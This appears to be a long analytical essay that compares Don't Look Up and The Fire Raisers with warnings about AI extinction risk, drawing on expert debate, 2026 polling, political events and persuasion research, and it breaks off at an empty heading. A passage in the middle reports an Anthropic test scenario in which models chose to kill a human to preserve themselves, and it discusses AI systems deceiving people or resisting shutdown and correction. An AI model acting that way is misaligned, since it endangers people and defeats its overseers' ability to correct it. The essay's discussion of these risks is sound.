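| Extinction would be acceptable | "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid"; "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" |
| Nobody can prevent it | "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" |

Tegmark argues that superintelligence is possible because intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. He challenges people who disagree to name tasks that AI will never perform. Others expect progress to stop near the human level, and he answers them with an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Some experts reply that language models are unlikely to improve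 themselves quickly. Tegmark answers that AI need not keep its present design. He compares it to humans, who became powerful by inventing printing and universities rather than by growing bigger brains.

He explains the danger with the example of the West African black rhino. People drove it extinct without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other uses for its horns and habitat. He also gives four old rules for avoiding an intelligence explosion, all of which the industry had broken: don't teach a powerful AI to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't let outside programmers build on it, and don't start an arms race.

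He supports work on bias, surveillance and job losses, but says that none of these will matter if everyone is dead. He thinks companies avoid the subject because they fear regulation, and researchers because they fear for their funding. He agrees that superintelligence could cure disease and end poverty, provided that its goals match ours. He thinks only the machine would win a race with China. He also argues that people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor cannot assume it will be conscious or kind, and that giving up guarantees failure.

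Readers who already feared AI liked the essay. One of them, in the forum post *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, called it a favourite to send to newcomers and predicted that critics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, would struggle to find an equally good comparison for their side. That may be true, but one reason the asteroid comparison is hard to answer is that it assumes the asteroid is real, which makes each response sound absurd.

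### The case for the views Tegmark mocks

Most of the 13 responses have a reasonable version when applied to AI. The claim about timing has weakened the most. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and it was reasonable then to think that rules for unknown machines would be guesswork. That is much harder to argue now that leading companies say they intend to build superintelligence within a decade. People can still doubt that progress would be as explosive as Good described, because building chips and power stations and running experiments takes time, however clever the designer.

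The worry about distraction is reasonable if public attention is limited and present harms already have victims. After the 2023 extinction statement, Ng's education company published a letter called *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, which asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead. The objection about China also has a serious version, which is that less careful developers take the lead if only the most careful ones pause. Tegmark concedes that no company can pause alone. A fatalist can add that work on making the technology safer would do more good than work on an unenforceable ban.

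In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most detailed case that people will survive superintelligence. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book compares training AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced humans who love ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives developers equally little control over what a system ends up wanting.

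Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is closer to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. They also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try, because there is a long range of systems between a harmless AI and one that could conquer the world. Systems in that range may resist control in some ways but could not take over. They place Microsoft in that range, since nobody can just switch it off but it cannot take over the world. Developers can observe what goes wrong with such systems and correct it, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. Barnett and colleagues think this is already happening, because each generation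 of language models has followed instructions better than the last.

This is a much better argument than "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us", and it identifies something the asteroid comparison leaves out, which is the chance to practise on weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. But correcting mistakes one by one works only if people notice them and the fixes still hold in systems able to hide a fault or resist repair. Better obedience in weaker models is encouraging evidence that people can notice mistakes, but little evidence that the fixes will hold in such systems. In the forum discussion below Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader also doubted that human-like motives would be much comfort, arguing that a single person who became superintelligent could be a disaster for everyone else without wanting anything alien.

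### Sirota on superintelligence

In 2026 Sirota, who shares credit for the film's story but did not write the screenplay, gave his view of the comparison in an interview titled *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. The interviewer was Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at 50 percent. Sirota called superintelligence "genuinely terrifying" and likened it to contact with a cleverer species from another planet, which he thought would be frightening because humans have treated less clever species badly. He also said that he was no technologist and did not feel qualified to judge how real the prospect was.

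Sirota at first gave no number for the risk from AI and said he was not a doomer, because humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years without blowing itself up. He later agreed when Shapira suggested that his probability must be above 10 percent, and later still he said it was "way higher than 10%". This is a loose estimate, and the 10 percent threshold was Shapira's. When Shapira asked what would most likely have killed everyone if humans were gone by 2100, Sirota said he might have named AI a few weeks earlier but was now more worried about nuclear war because of the conflict with Iran.

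Politics makes him feel that he is inside his own film. He thinks it "insane" that the Trump administration has tried to stop American states from regulating AI. He wants at least a pause in building data centres, and what scares him most is that developers are not making an off switch their priority. He no longer describes the film as being about climate change in particular, and said it is "really about whether we have a cognitive ability as a society to focus". He doubts that any film could now focus people's attention as he believes *WarGames* did in the 1980s. He finds some hope in polls that show how unpopular AI and big technology companies have become.

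Sirota suspects AI companies of exaggerating how many jobs AI will destroy, because the story attracts investors. The same suspicion could apply when company heads warn of extinction, but it applies less to researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings Sirota said he had seen directly. In an earlier episode of his podcast Lever Time, he interviewed Tegmark about the proposed pause. The programme's description said there was a small probability that AI "becomes the Terminator".

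### How well the comet fits

The largest difference between the comet and AI is certainty. Mindy gives the impact a probability of 99.78 percent. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, so Tegmark's "half" was at the upper end of that range. The figures are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

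A hypothetical example shows why defenders of the comparison think a 5 percent risk is enough for it to hold. Suppose that a pause in AI development would halve the risk of extinction but delay new medicines, and that ten million people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive and a 99.78 percent risk of extinction, the pause would save almost four billion lives on average. At a 5 percent risk it would save 200 million, still 20 times the number lost to the delay. The pause would save more lives than it lost at any risk above 0.25 percent. Tegmark's argument has the same form, so he can replace McKay's near-certain comet with an asteroid that poses a 10 percent risk.

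Critics reply that the calculation starts from the number they dispute. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) states in its subtitle that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean that it will happen. An astronomer's 10 percent would come from measured positions and known errors, and other astronomers with the same data would get nearly the same figure. The survey's 5 percent is the median of widely varying opinions. For example, ten answers of 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 91 percent would have the same median and mean as the survey. If ten astronomers disagreed that much about a comet, people would conclude that nobody yet knew its orbit.

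Real comets show how much the argument depends on the probability. An engineer whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's second post puts the chance of a ten-kilometre comet hitting Earth at about one in 100 million a year, or 80 deaths a year on average. A reader of Slow Boring thought keeping a deflection mission ready would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few people would spend to prevent that many deaths. Defenders therefore can't rely on the size of the catastrophe alone. They also need a probability that is small but not tiny, and some reason to think that a pause would reduce it. But deep disagreement is no reason to put the risk at zero. A critic who wants to reject the pause in the example has to be confident that the risk is below 0.25 percent, and the same lack of data makes that confidence hard to justify.

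Critics who say that doom stories cannot be falsified are challenging the basis for such probabilities. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, but dismiss good behaviour because companies train their systems to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, its first real test comes too late to be useful. Mindy's theory, by contrast, predicts where the comet will be tomorrow night, so anybody with a good telescope could catch a mistake months before the impact.

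A reader on the forum replied that some dangerous behaviour, such as sustained deception, requires abilities that present systems may lack. If so, its absence today is not reassuring, and a sound argument about future systems still has some value. This explains why there is no decisive test. A better reply is that parts of the theory do make predictions about weaker systems, for example that some of them will deceive people or resist being shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a hypothetical scenario built by Anthropic, in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems sometimes misbehave, but consider the behaviour rare and more human than alien. The two sides would learn more from tests for which they had made different predictions in advance. The optimists have a similar difficulty, because success with systems that people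 can still correct would not prove that people could correct systems able to prevent it.

McKay's comet eventually becomes visible to everyone. *Don't Look Up Film Review*, a LessWrong post that likens the comet to superintelligence among other threats, calls this the only unrealistic part of the film. A dangerous AI might look like a useful product until very late. But AI systems already fail in small ways that people can study, whereas a comet does no damage before it lands. A reader of Slow Boring suggested that a more realistic film would begin with years of false alarms in the press, so that nobody believed the real one. That version would fit AI well, because plays and films have depicted murderous robots for a century.

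The film also has a deadline. Mainzer wanted four or five years between discovery and impact, because a spacecraft takes that long to build, but McKay kept it to six months for drama. The researchers' 5 percent had no date attached, which makes any particular delay easy to defend. Shapira told Sirota that humanity had months or years left and probably not decades, while others expect far longer. Orlean wastes time when she decides to sit tight and assess, because the astronomers already know the orbit. Waiting is more sensible with AI, since researchers are still learning how it behaves, but companies also use the time to make their systems more powerful.

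Unlike the comet, AI is made by people, who could in principle stop building it. But they would have to stop together, and each company or country fears that another will continue. The film comes closest to this situation when Orlean calls off the mission, because humanity is then in danger through the choice of people who believe they can manage the threat. Another difference is that her government gives up a plan with an 81 percent chance of working, whereas Tegmark admits that AI safety researchers have no trustworthy plan for superintelligence, which is why he asks for time.

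People most often compare the AI industry to the film's plot about Isherwell's mining scheme. Shapira played Sirota a montage that cut between Isherwell's speeches and real ones, including an estimate by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth at least $15 quadrillion. Mother Jones' essay points out that Isherwell is sincere. He believes that the comet will end poverty, and is deeply offended when Mindy calls him a businessman. Heads of AI companies promise cures and abundance with similar conviction, but some of them, unlike Isherwell, also say publicly that the result could be "lights out for all of us", as Sam Altman put it. AI is also already useful, whereas the comet's metals benefit nobody unless the plan succeeds. Shapira, who thinks that AI may kill everyone within ten years, told Sirota that it now does the programming he had done for 20 years, and that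 he knows of nothing that could replace it.

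## Whether the public dismisses the risk

Most people who answer polls about AI say it could threaten humanity, but few rank it among their main political concerns. They differ from Frisch's householder and the crowds at President Orlean's rallies, who refuse to admit that they are in danger. Ranking the risk below other concerns may be a milder form of denial or a sensible response to an uncertain warning.

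### Fear and priority

The gap between believing in the risk and making it a priority is clearest in a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

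That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. They were roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, while about one in 18 of all other voters put AI in their top two. Both ratios are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

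The title's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter can care a good deal about the issue they rank third. For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked registered voters about 16 issues one at a time, so nobody had to choose between them. Forty-four percent said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th, far behind the economy at 84 percent but slightly ahead of environment and climate policy at 41. Neither survey shows how many of these voters had extinction in mind. Some were surely thinking of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork, so the share who treat extinction as a priority is probably smaller than either figure suggests.

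### How wording moves the totals

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who feared the worst from AI ranged from 17 to 73 percent, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll from September. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico that same month, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists the answers. YouGov asked about technology in general.

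| Poll | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Public First, via The Blaze | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | They are very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Public First, via The Blaze | There is at least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% |
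| The Argument, via Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, via The Blaze | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" sets a low bar, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. Calling the outcome "likely" requires a much higher estimate. Public First's three totals come from the same people on the same days and differ only in the threshold used. YouGov's lower figure is odd if taken literally, because AI is a technology, and everyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. YouGov asked at a different time, but it also asked whether technology *will* end the human race, and its question did not prompt people to think of AI.

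When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The 73 percent therefore includes people who fear human misuse of AI more than losing control of it.

The pattern is similar in other rich countries. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average, 12 percent thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, a smaller share than in the United States alone. Support for pausing the development of more powerful AI ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

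Answers about policy depend on the options as well. Public First offered Americans a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48 percent chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. In a YouGov survey described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to stay ahead of China.

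Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people for years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and its results are the best guide to change over time. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. The question is about daily life, so fear of extinction may have changed differently. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) gives a figure close to Public First's 63 percent, but the question in that earlier poll was about a threat to civilisation, so the match may be a coincidence.

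### Three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people live with the knowledge of atrocities, and in *States of Denial* (2001) he described three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the fact itself, as when someone insists that a machine can never outthink a human. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but give it a harmless meaning. For example, someone might agree that the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction but say the warnings are advertising. In implicatory denial, people accept the fact and its meaning but not what follows for their own conduct, as when a voter expects AI to cause extinction but never asks a candidate about it.

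In The Fire Raisers, Biedermann accepts a laugh as proof that Schmitz is no arsonist and treats Eisenring's confession as a joke. Although he was suspicious from the start, he serves the two men a goose dinner.

Few people in the polls flatly deny the danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, a quarter of Americans were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and in the six countries Public First polled, between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. Doubt about how capable AI will become is more common. Android Central (2025) reported a Yahoo and YouGov poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. According to the article's headline, most Americans also think AI will destroy humanity one day, so some people must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because a machine could do terrible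 damage without being cleverer than people, but the combination suggests that many had not thought the matter through.

Interpretive denial is harder to measure, since it depends on what people think the warnings are for. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who give some of the warnings, and Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. But distrust of a company can lead people to dismiss its warning as a sales pitch or to doubt its promise to keep the danger under control.

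Implicatory denial best describes the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who expect extinction but rank other issues higher. The label still needs care, because Cohen wrote about events that had already happened, and calling people deniers assumes that what they deny is true. The belief that AI will never surpass human intelligence looks less plausible every year, but it is still a forecast. Implicatory denial also presupposes a duty to act, and it is unclear what a private citizen who accepts the warning ought to do.

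### Proposed causes

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists more than a dozen explanations for why people dismiss the risk. The guide presents almost no data on AI to support them, and several come from research on other dangers.

Of the possible causes of dismissal, unfamiliarity is the one researchers have come closest to testing on AI itself. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. People who said they knew a lot about AI were neither more nor less concerned than people who said they knew little. This is modest evidence, because participants rated their own knowledge and only one said they knew nothing about AI. Research on other risks gives even less support to the idea that unfamiliarity causes dismissal. In *Perception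 of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that laypeople judge a hazard mainly by how much they dread it. Unfamiliarity mattered less, and it tended to make a hazard seem more dangerous.

People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is better documented. If AI could handle one-hour tasks today and that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours after a year and 64 after two. Someone who expected the same gain in the second year as in the first would predict 15. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to predict a rapidly rising pollution index, and most answers were far too low. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that correcting this error in the first months of the Covid pandemic increased Americans' support for social distancing. No similar experiment on AI progress seems to exist, and misjudged growth can't explain the voters who already expect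 extinction.

The idea that people avoid AI risk because they avoid thinking about death draws on *The Denial of Death* (1973) by the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Psychologists later built a theory on Becker's work and tested it by asking people to write about their own deaths, then measuring how strongly they defended their culture. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a replication across more than a dozen laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the standard results. The evidence on AI is only anecdotal. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying of the danger that he "didn’t want to think too much about it", but he was explaining how hard it is to accept that decades of one's own work might be harmful. Pride in one's work is a different motive from fear of death, and it wouldn't apply to most voters, who have not spent their careers building AI.

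Limited attention explains more. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war and 34 percent climate change, so AI is only one of several concerns even among extinction risks. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less. The same pattern for AI would produce polls like The Argument's. Nobody has yet shown that this pattern holds for AI, which would require following the same people as other crises come and go.

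In Travis M.'s survey, 43 percent of participants worried more about what AI would do to society than about what it would do to them, and only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves. That can be reasonable for deepfakes or lost jobs, but it makes no sense for extinction, which would include anyone alive at the time. People who think of AI as a problem for society may not realize this. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain the gap in their own poll similarly, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. For example, most voters opposed a ban on automation except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where AI has already arrived.

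People may also feel powerless. PauseAI likens learning of the risk to being diagnosed with a cancer that has no treatment. Studies of health warnings suggest that frightened people are more likely to act when they think they can do something that works, but those studies were about smoking and disease. On AI extinction, pollsters have mostly asked what people fear and which policies they favour, rather than whether they feel able to do anything about it.

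Finally, people may be waiting for others to react. In an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room through a vent. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those who sat with two actors who carried on writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that people need a public signal that makes it socially acceptable to react. The laughter in the White House briefing room in 2023 would be the opposite signal. The experimental result is strong and applying it to AI is plausible, but the students could all see the smoke, whereas many people may not see a comparable sign of danger from AI.

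### What people do when they hear a warning

Sociologists who study disasters have found that people rarely panic the way crowds in films do and often delay instead. People who hear a warning usually look for confirmation first, by turning on the television, ringing a relative or watching what the neighbours do, which the researchers call milling. In its guide, PauseAI attributes such delay to normalcy bias, the assumption that life will go on as usual. It cites survivors of the attacks on the World Trade Center, who waited six minutes on average before they left, and about 1,000 of whom first shut down computers or finished other office tasks.

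Delaying a response to an alarm can be rational, since most alarms in most offices are false. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed decades of research on public warnings and found that people act more readily when a warning is specific, consistent and repeated, comes from sources they trust, and tells them what to do and by when. It also helps if people can see the hazard for themselves, such as a flood or smoke.

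Warnings about AI extinction do badly on nearly all of these counts. Experts contradict one another, some of the warnings come from companies that most people distrust, and nobody can name a date. The usual instruction is to support a policy, which is much vaguer than an order to leave the building. Disaster researchers would therefore expect even people who took the danger seriously to hesitate and look for confirmation, and would expect a better response if the warnings agreed. The analogy is limited because this research concerns storms, floods and fires that arrive within hours or days, with warnings from forecasters whose record the public can check.

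False alarms matter too. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. PauseAI points out that many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong. That is a fair reason for scepticism, but a weaker one than a record of false tornado warnings, because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. The record would consist entirely of failures whether the risk was large or small.

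### Reasons to rank it low

A voter can take the risk seriously and still have good reasons to rank it below food prices. A vote is useful only where candidates differ, and many candidates offered no plan for superintelligence. People also want many things that they never list as top issues. Hardly anyone would name aviation safety, for example, but almost everyone expects the government to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 91 percent thought it at least somewhat important for the country to have guardrails. Those majorities suggest that people have noticed the danger and expect somebody else to handle it, rather than that they dismiss it.

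The uncertainty of the claim is another reason. Someone who has heard Turing Award winners disagree about it may wait for better evidence and attend to definite needs, such as paying the rent. As the earlier example of the pause showed, a small probability of everyone dying can still justify large sacrifices, but that argument applies more to government policy than to how one voter should answer a question about the midterms.

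The people who said that extinction was *likely* cannot use this defence, because they did not call the probability small. Some may expect extinction to come long after their deaths, and some may think nothing can stop it. Others probably did not hold the view firmly, since ticking "likely" has no consequences and a person who has never considered the question has to answer it in a few seconds. That would explain why the answer had so little connection with political priorities, and it would mean that the 27 percent exaggerates real belief rather than measuring denial. Pollsters could find out by asking the same people how soon they expect extinction, how sure they are, and what they would give up to prevent it.

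Even a reasonable ranking can have a bad result, because politicians pay attention to what voters put first. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, against 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. If voters leave the matter to officials, and officials wait until voters rank it higher, nobody acts. Jain expects opinion to shift quickly once a problem becomes real, as it did after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would shift it. A crisis of job losses would be painful but recoverable, whereas after a loss of control over AI it might be too late to act.

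### What officials, voters and companies did in 2026

The American response to AI risk in September 2026 only partly resembled President Orlean's delays. After several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown. The Blaze reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed it was time to pace development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race, a reason close to one of the replies on Tegmark's asteroid list. Soon afterwards he announced plans for an "AI force", according to Irtafax.

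Alarm about AI has crossed party lines in a way that *Don't Look Up* does not depict. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum where Sanders appeared alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Sanders complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Voters, however, differ by party over the remedy. In Public First's poll, Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by only 44 percent to 40, and nearly half thought America should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed the calls for caution, although Digi24 noted that the European Union had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI.

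Voters acted on AI in November's midterm elections, mostly by limiting construction. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and related building, including an outright ban in Ohio. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by survey researchers, draws on their August poll, in which 65 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the closest any of the published answers came to fear of losing control.

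A ban on data centres may slow AI a little, whatever its motive. But a campaign about water and noise could end if companies built quieter sites that used less water, and the risk of extinction would be unchanged. The votes do suggest that people will act on AI when they have a clear yes-or-no decision to make locally. This lends some support to the idea that powerlessness holds them back on the larger question.

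AI's importance in the campaign is easy to exaggerate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But voters could name many major factors, and about nine in ten named government corruption in the full results (CBS News, 2026). Asked for the most important issue, voters ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The publication Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

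International action has so far consisted largely of requests. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot impose one. The world governments in McKay's film launch a rival rocket within weeks, faster than diplomats have managed anything on AI, but a comet is a more definite target.

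A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the methods that keep its models to their intended goals. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Neither work contains a similar step, since Isherwell never postpones anything and Frisch's arsonists wait only until they have matches. But the delay is small. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It will gain much more time only if other developers also delay, by choice or because governments compel them.

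## How stories may change beliefs, and how they may mislead

Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, so a film or play can do more to change how likely or urgent the danger seems than to make them aware of it. Psychologists and communication researchers have several theories of how a story could do that and why it might fail. They have tested these theories mainly on subjects such as health and prejudice, so applying them to AI existential risk is an informed guess.

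### Absorption and identification

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on its events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that it changes beliefs in several ways. Absorbed readers temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story, and they have little wish or ability to argue with it. The events feel a little like personal experience. Readers also grow attached to the characters and give their views more weight.

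In their first experiment, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. Some read it as a newspaper report and others as a short story in a literary magazine. Students who scored high on a scale of absorption thought such killings were more common than low scorers did, by a little under half a standard deviation. Labeling the account as fact or fiction made almost no difference. If the same is true of films about AI, telling viewers that a film is fiction won't stop it from influencing them.

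Absorption was not randomly assigned, so people who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs that matched the story weakened too. Other researchers' attempts to do the same have had mixed results. Ratcliff and Sun (2020) pooled studies and found that stories provoke slightly less counterarguing than plain messages (a correlation of −0.13).

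At the end of *Don't Look Up*, Mindy has dinner with his family and friends as the comet strikes. Transportation theory predicts that viewers absorbed in this scene will leave more convinced that leaders can waste a clear warning, while viewers distracted by the famous cast will change less. A meta-analysis, *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion*, found that familiarity with a story's topic was one of the strongest influences. The film may therefore work best on people who already follow the subject and least need persuading. Frisch's play should change beliefs less, because Biedermann repeatedly interrupts the audience's absorption by talking to them. Brecht would have seen this as an advantage, because he thought absorbed spectators stopped thinking.

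*Antecedents of identification*, by Cohen and Tal-Or, defines identification as taking on a character's emotions, perspective and goals. The viewer wants what the character wants, and so comes to see the issue from the character's side. To test this, De Graaf and colleagues gave 120 people the same story from the viewpoint of one of two characters with opposing goals in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (2012). The viewpoint affected whom readers identified with, and their attitudes shifted to match. Igartua's *Identification with characters and narrative persuasion through fictional feature films* found that identification also predicted how much a full-length film affected attitudes and beliefs, although prediction alone doesn't establish cause.

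Identification with Biedermann could explain why the first Zurich audience took *The Fire Raisers* as a warning about Communists. When Schmitz walks into the living room, spectators who identify with Biedermann see an intruder and learn to fear intruders, while more detached spectators notice Biedermann's vanity and excuses. If both groups applied the play to AI, the theory predicts that the first would worry about a treacherous machine and the second about the people who let it in.

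### Vivid, repeated and prominent dangers

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called the availability heuristic. Most of their participants thought that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter. They were wrong, and they made this mistake because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Carroll (1978) showed that imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 presidential election, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

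Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, the effort of imagining them made it seem less likely. Loss of control over AI resembles the vague disease, because few people have a clear picture of it.

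The comet in *Don't Look Up* gives viewers a clear picture of extinction, but not of how AI might cause it. The theory therefore predicts that the film will make comet strikes seem more likely to most viewers, but will make an AI catastrophe seem more likely only to those who already compare the comet with AI. Even these effects may be too much to expect, since Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the research and found surprisingly little evidence that vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones.

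Cultivation theory concerns years of viewing rather than one film. Gerbner and Gross (1976) argued that television repeats the same patterns, such as frequent violence, until heavy viewers believe the world is like that. In their surveys, heavy viewers gave higher estimates of the danger of violence than light viewers. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) pooled five decades of such research and found an average correlation of about 0.11, so the amount people watched accounted for only about one percent of the differences in their beliefs. Even this may overstate the effect, because most of these studies compare heavier and lighter viewers, and frightened people may stay at home and watch more television.

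Someone who has watched dozens of satires about selfish politicians may find President Orlean's decision to "sit tight and assess" normal and expect a real government to treat a warning about AI the same way. Seeing her decision alone would not have this effect, and people who seldom watch such satires should be less cynical. The most familiar portrayal of AI itself on screen is the hostile machine.

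Agenda-setting is the theory most relevant to voters who think extinction likely but rank it low among their concerns. It holds that the media have more influence over which problems people think about than over their opinions on those problems. McCombs and Shaw (1972) compared news coverage of the 1968 American presidential campaign with the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important, and the two rankings nearly matched. Editors might have been following their audience, so Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) ran an experiment. They edited several days of television news to include extra stories on one problem, such as weak national defence, and viewers came to rate it more important.

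An essay in The Conversation expected *Don't Look Up* to draw attention to climate change in this way, whether people loved the film or hated it. There is less reason for hope about AI under this theory, because the astronomers' plea to "just look up" should lead viewers to give a higher priority to whatever they think the comet represents, such as climate change. Only viewers who take it for AI should give AI a higher priority. People who never saw the film might also be affected by the news coverage, which was mostly about the climate.

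### How large the effects are

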